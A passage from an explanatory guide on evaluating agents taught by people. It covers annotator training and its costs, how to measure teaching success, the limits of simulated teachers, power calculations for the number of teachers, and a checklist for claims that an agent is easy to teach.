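
The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the model that the researchers were steering them towards.

| Change | Model | Without it | With it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Train people | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
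| Train people | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Reword the question, in a game with luck | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |
| Reword the question, in a game with luck | Improvement in prospects | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |

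Showing the quantity is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training is practical and had large effects, but the trained groups also got a different question. Those trained in summed reward, for example, had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is more a calculation than a preference.

The significance tests also overstate the strength of the results because they treat several hundred choices as independent, although in every experiment but the first these came from nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment for failing checks of attention and understanding.

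Regret training may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in summed reward, and felt less able to work out the quantity they were taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people already lean that way.

Choices that fit the model don't guarantee a better agent. Training people to judge clips by summed reward raised their agreement with that model by 22 percentage points, but the reward functions learned from their choices produced good behaviour less often than those learned from untrained people's choices. This is probably because too few of the randomly generated clips showed the van reaching its destination early, and learning with the summed-reward model requires such clips. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved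 the results.

### Who should adapt

Training teachers can be quick and effective, but it doesn't help people who don't receive it, which is the fairness concern Chuang and colleagues raised. In the robot study, policies taught by people who had guided practice completed the two-object task 55% of the time, while policies taught by people without it never did. A household robot that needed trained teachers would be of little use to most visitors, because they wouldn't have had the training.

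A more serious objection is that training can replace what people mean with what the algorithm expects. After the driving experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. Those trained in summed reward averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret. Many in the first group had followed a rule they only partly accepted, and nobody could have told this from their choices.

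Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change what people value, only how they express it. This is plausible in their experiments, where they gave everyone the same points to maximise. When annotators judge by their own values, a designer has no such standard to check against. The researchers also argue that even a perfect description of how people choose might be less useful than choices that an algorithm can learn from efficiently. That is a good reason to train annotators, provided their choices still reflect what they care about.

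People may also have no preference until they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, point to decades of research in which people gave answers without holding a real opinion, or made up a preference from cues in the context. If so, "Which do you prefer?" isn't a neutral question either. This strengthens the case for caution, because an annotator with no firm view is easy to steer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers to different questions. A person who likes how a clip turned out but thinks the decision was poor could then say both.

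Cakmak and Thomaz answer a related criticism, that calling untrained teachers "suboptimal" blames them for the machine's peculiarities. They say the term applies only to the learners they tested, and that the same examples might be ideal for a different learner.

The objection about meaning also applies less to their kind of advice, because a person who follows it still decides what counts as an angry face and changes only which faces she shows. In contrast, an annotator who has learned that the higher-scoring path is always better no longer decides which path is better.

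### Choose between training and redesign

Before coaching anyone, the designer should check that perfect teaching would work. She can simulate a teacher who follows the algorithm's assumptions exactly, using the same examples or clips that people will see. If the agent still behaves badly, she has to change the learner or the material.

She should also check whether a different assumption fits untrained people better. In the main training experiment, summed reward agreed with 53.7% of untrained people's choices and regret with 68.8%. Switching from summed reward to regret therefore raised agreement by about 15 percentage points without any training, and training people in regret added about seven more.

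Training makes most sense for a few people who will teach for a long time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $7.50 for a session with training and $3.75 for one without, because training roughly doubled the length of the session. That is worth the extra time for an annotator who will compare thousands of clips, but not for a museum visitor who will correct a robot twice. A team that expects to replace the algorithm within months may also have to rewrite the advice and retrain everyone.

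A pilot should include people who get the advice and people who don't. The designer should check the log to see whether people followed the advice, because many who make mistakes won't realize it. If the advice affects people's answers as well as their choice of examples, she should ask them how often they agree with it, and reconsider the model if they often disagree. If people understand a step but keep getting it wrong, as with the near misses, the learner should take over that step by asking questions.

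## Test the agent with real teachers

A pilot shows the designer what to change. To find out whether people can teach the finished agent, she needs a stricter study, in which she decides beforehand who will teach, what they will teach and what counts as success. Many researchers don't run such a study. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm with anyone except the authors, and only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts.

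### Set up the test

The teachers should resemble the agent's future users in whatever might affect their teaching, such as their experience with machines or the language they speak. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by age, gender, education or computing background among their 16 participants. But 12 of them had a background in AI or machine learning, so the study had little chance of detecting a problem specific to people without one.

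Next, the designer writes down the target policy in a form she can check, such as "every mug ends up above the kettle, wherever it starts". If people will teach their own preferences, she should ask each person to state them before the lesson. An engineer's scoring formula can be a poor substitute for those preferences. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a hand-made reward matched a human annotator's choices in only 60.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, when guessing would match about 50%. The policy trained on the annotator's choices still performed the intended loop in simulation and in real flight.

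The agent should then be tested without its teacher, because during a lesson it may be exploring at random, and the teacher may be helping it recover from mistakes. Muslimani and Taylor therefore freeze the policy, turn off exploration and average the results of ten attempts.

A solo test should include situations that nobody taught. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm, then replayed each recording in its original setup. This shows whether a demonstration was accurate but, as they point out, not whether a robot could learn from it to handle a new setup.

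Comparing people with two simulated teachers makes the results easier to interpret. An ideal teacher, limited to the same buttons and examples as people, shows how far people fall short. Huang and colleagues also simulated a teacher who chose examples at random, which shows how much careful choice adds.

The other comparison is with a learner that ignores feedback. It shows how often the agent would succeed without teaching and how much people's ratings reflect their expectations. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who read that a system adapted to them expected to perform better and still believed after using it that it had helped, but the researchers found no effect on their performance.

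### Measure the teaching and the result

| Measure | How to take it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of all teachers whose learner passes the solo test | Leaving out people who gave up |
| Teaching time | Minutes or steps until the learner can pass | Averaging only the successes |
| Performance on new cases | Solo test in situations nobody taught | New cases that are nearly copies of old ones |
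| Teacher's accuracy | Her prediction of the learner's results, compared with those results | Overestimates and underestimates that cancel out |
| Workload | A questionnaire straight after teaching | Having no other method to compare it with |

The designer should always report teaching time next to the success rate. Suppose ten people teach agent A and ten teach agent B, with a limit of 40 minutes. Everyone succeeds with A in 20 minutes. Two people succeed with B in 10 minutes, and the other eight fail. Averaging only the successful sessions makes B look twice as fast.

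Time is usually a fairer measure of effort than the number of pieces of feedback. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, note that 100 comparisons require a person to judge twice as many clips as 100 ratings. Kompatscher and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people seven three-minute rounds with each interface.

Huang and colleagues measured a teacher's accuracy by asking how well she thought the learner understood a rule, converting her answer to a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the learner's actual performance on that rule. If her answer converts to 0.9 and the learner scores 0.4, the discrepancy is +0.5, which means she overrates the learner's understanding. A discrepancy of −0.5 from another teacher would bring the average to zero, so the designer should also report the average size of the discrepancy, ignoring its sign.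 The designer can also reuse the pilot's questions about specific actions.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, effort and similar burdens. Kharyal and colleagues' eight participants gave up to 100 ratings per task and put their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests the job was manageable. It doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing, because nobody in the study made comparisons, or that the new algorithm is less work for teachers than the old one, because both learned from the same ratings.

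### When satisfaction and success disagree

Vanc and colleagues' participants taught a robot in three ways: guiding its arm by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures. All eight said guiding the arm was easiest, and it was the quickest method on every task. The robot's replays also succeeded most often with this method when the task was to touch a point with a probe or wrap a cable. But when the task was to pick up a peg, 88.0% of replays succeeded after people guided the arm and 99.2% after they used the joystick. With eight people this difference could be luck, but a designer who only asked which method felt easiest would have missed it.

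A teacher can also enjoy working with a robot that she can't predict. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), people thought a robot that learned from their pushes was more understanding and more collaborative than one that only gave way to them, but no more predictable. A teacher who likes her robot but can't predict it won't know when to check its work.

Sometimes the measure of success is wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An automatic check compares the final database with the expected one. Users rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can reject a valid alternative solution, and a customer may not notice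 a wrong entry in a database she can't see. The designer should read the conversations where the check's result and the user's rating differ before deciding which is right.

Satisfaction and success often rise together. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the agent that people found less frustrating and more intelligent also trained faster and earned more reward from the same amount of input. But Mirsky and colleagues warn that even when both are high, the user may have misconceptions or depend too much on the agent. They recommend measuring whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately. For example, a designer could plant a mistake after the lesson and see whether the teacher catches it.

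### What simulated teachers assume

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers often replace them with a program that knows the true value of each behaviour. When it compares A with B, it typically prefers A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(value of A − value of B)))

This is the usual preference formula with β added to set how reliable the teacher is. If A is better by 1, the program picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. Researchers call such a teacher "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann rational". Other scripted teachers start with perfect answers and change some at random. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes scripted teachers with noise that altered 16% or 28% of their answers.

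In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), Lindner and El-Assady argue that these models are too simple. People's feedback depends on their character and knowledge. It also depends on context, since a doctor may judge a medical system's advice more carefully than most people judge a phone assistant's. And it changes as people learn, tire or lose interest. Lindner (2023) summarises the usual model as having fixed preferences and constant noise. A benchmark called B-Pref adds some irrational habits, such as giving too much weight to recent events, but Lindner and El-Assady point out that these aren't based on human data.

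Assuming that a teacher's errors are independent especially exaggerates how well an algorithm works. If a simulated teacher gets 28% of answers wrong at random, asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 14%. Asking a real teacher again helps much less because she tends to repeat her mistakes, as with the votes in Policy Shaping.

People can also disagree with the true reward for good reasons. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers saw each clip's score, but in some comparisons most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Random errors can't explain a consistent majority, since a noisily rational teacher picks the higher-scoring clip more often than not.

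Lindner and El-Assady set out 18 research questions but report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how much the simplification matters in practice. They also accept that more realistic models will make learning harder. To measure the simplification's effect, researchers have to run the same algorithm with both kinds of teacher.

### The same algorithm with both kinds of teacher

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted teachers with real people on seven sets of robot data. The average score was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people, but the difference varied by task. With people, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking task and rose from 105.7 to 109.3 on a hopping task. The paper also prints identical scripted results for two tasks, possibly through a copying error, so the scripted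 average may be slightly off.

Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between simulated and human ratings, even though people differed greatly, using anywhere from 4 to 12 rating levels and often giving different ratings to clips with similar true scores. Muslimani and Taylor's algorithm also did about equally well with simulated and human teachers on the one task where they report the comparison.

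These results support using simulated teachers to compare algorithms on short, well-defined tasks, but they are weaker evidence about live teaching. Kharyal and colleagues' participants rated a fixed set of clips, so they never saw the learner improve and had no reason to raise their standards. Muslimani and Taylor deliberately chose tasks that needed few answers. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that results with simulated and human teachers can differ, and that researchers don't yet know which features of human feedback cause the difference.

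Simulated users built from language models have shown larger gaps. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered more information at the start and rarely lost patience. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Prompting another model to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

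Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too poor on hard ones. Swapping the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a designer who relied on them could miss problems that affect those groups.

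Imperfect simulations of people can still be useful for practice. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained on simulated users learned ways of asking questions that also worked with real people. But people answered fewer of its questions than the simulation of impatience had allowed for, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. Simulated cooks in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reproduced most of the differences between types of user, but they spoke to their assistant much more often than 45 real participants did. In both studies, people were asking an agent for help rather than training it, so the evidence about teaching is indirect.

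The TOSS framework's triggers, objectives, signals and strategies could make a simulated teacher more realistic, but the designer would still have to check it against people. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The designer should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. If she uses human data to improve the simulator, she should check it against people who didn't supply that data.

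### How many teachers to recruit

In Chuang and colleagues' four-tile task, people succeeded with about 51% of the most short-sighted dogs and 22% of the most far-sighted ones. A designer might expect a difference that large between two versions of her agent, in a test where each teacher trains one version once.

She first chooses how often she is willing to be wrong. With 5% significance, she has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. With 80% power, she has an 80% chance of detecting the difference she expects, if it is real. The number of teachers she needs in each group is roughly

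n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 51% and 22%,

n = 7.85 × (0.2499 + 0.1716)/0.0841 ≈ 39

To tell 51% from 47%, she would need

n = 7.85 × (0.2499 + 0.2491)/0.0016 ≈ 2,450

The second difference is about one-seventh the size of the first, and detecting it requires more than 60 times as many people. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, gives a slightly different formula, which requires 43 teachers in the first case and about the same number as before in the second. By the first formula, a study with ten teachers per group can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 77% against 23%. If such a study finds "no significant difference", the two versions may still differ a great deal.

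She can't reach 39 by having 13 people teach three times each. Someone who misunderstands the learner will probably fail all three times, so her second and third attempts add little information about other people. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike one person's results are. If ρ is 0.5, three trials each from 13 people are worth 39/2, or about 20 independent trials.

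A large number of trials can therefore be misleading. Vanc and colleagues' eight participants recorded 168 demonstrations, which the robot replayed more than 600 times. If ρ were as low as 0.2, 600 replays would give only about as much information as 38 independent trials. Retraining doesn't add teachers either. Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on each person's ratings, which shows how much results vary by chance between training runs, but not how much they vary between people. The simplest solution is to average each teacher's results into one score and compare the teachers.

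### Faults to look for in a paper

| Fault | How it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | A result such as "better in seven of ten sessions" | Luck |
| Paid online teachers | Recruitment through Mechanical Turk or Prolific, for a fixed fee | Owners who care more about the result, or give up sooner |
| Toy task | A small grid or a few objects, but a conclusion about robots in general | Failure on larger tasks |
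| Excluded failures | Fewer people in the results than in the recruitment figures | Teachers the agent doesn't suit |
| Short sessions | Fifteen minutes of teaching and no second visit | Fatigue, changing standards and forgotten lessons |

Kompatscher and colleagues' group interface won seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, luck alone would produce a result at least that strong about 17% of the time. Huang and colleagues paid online participants $3.75 for about 15 minutes, which was long enough to test a robot's predictions but too short to show whether people would keep attending to them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a way of using human feedback that all kinds of users found easy in a toy grid world but that was ineffective in the video game Infinite Mario, even for experts.

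Missing responses can be hard to spot. Vanc and colleagues report average workload ratings such as 1.71 and 2.29. Whole-number ratings from eight people can't produce those averages, but ratings from seven can, so one person's answers are probably missing. They did count a recording as a failure when it was too dangerous to replay repeatedly, which is better than leaving it out.

### Checklist for a claim that an agent is easy to teach

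- **Teachers:** Were they like the people who will use the agent, and did any of them have no technical background?
- **Target:** Did the researchers fix the target behaviour before teaching began, and would the teachers agree with how they scored it?
- **Solo test:** Did the learner work alone, with learning and exploration switched off, on cases nobody had taught?
- **Comparisons:** How did an ideal teacher do with the same interface, and how often did a learner that ignored feedback succeed?
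- **Failures:** Does the success rate include everyone who started, including people who gave up?
- **Effort:** How many minutes did teaching take, and was the workload lower than with another method?
- **Understanding:** Could teachers predict what the learner would do, including where it would fail?
- **Simulation:** If programs did the teaching, did people repeat enough of the test to show that the conclusion holds?
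- **Numbers:** How many separate teachers were there, and could a study of that size have detected a difference that matters?
- **Time:** Did anyone come back on another day to see whether the lesson had lasted?
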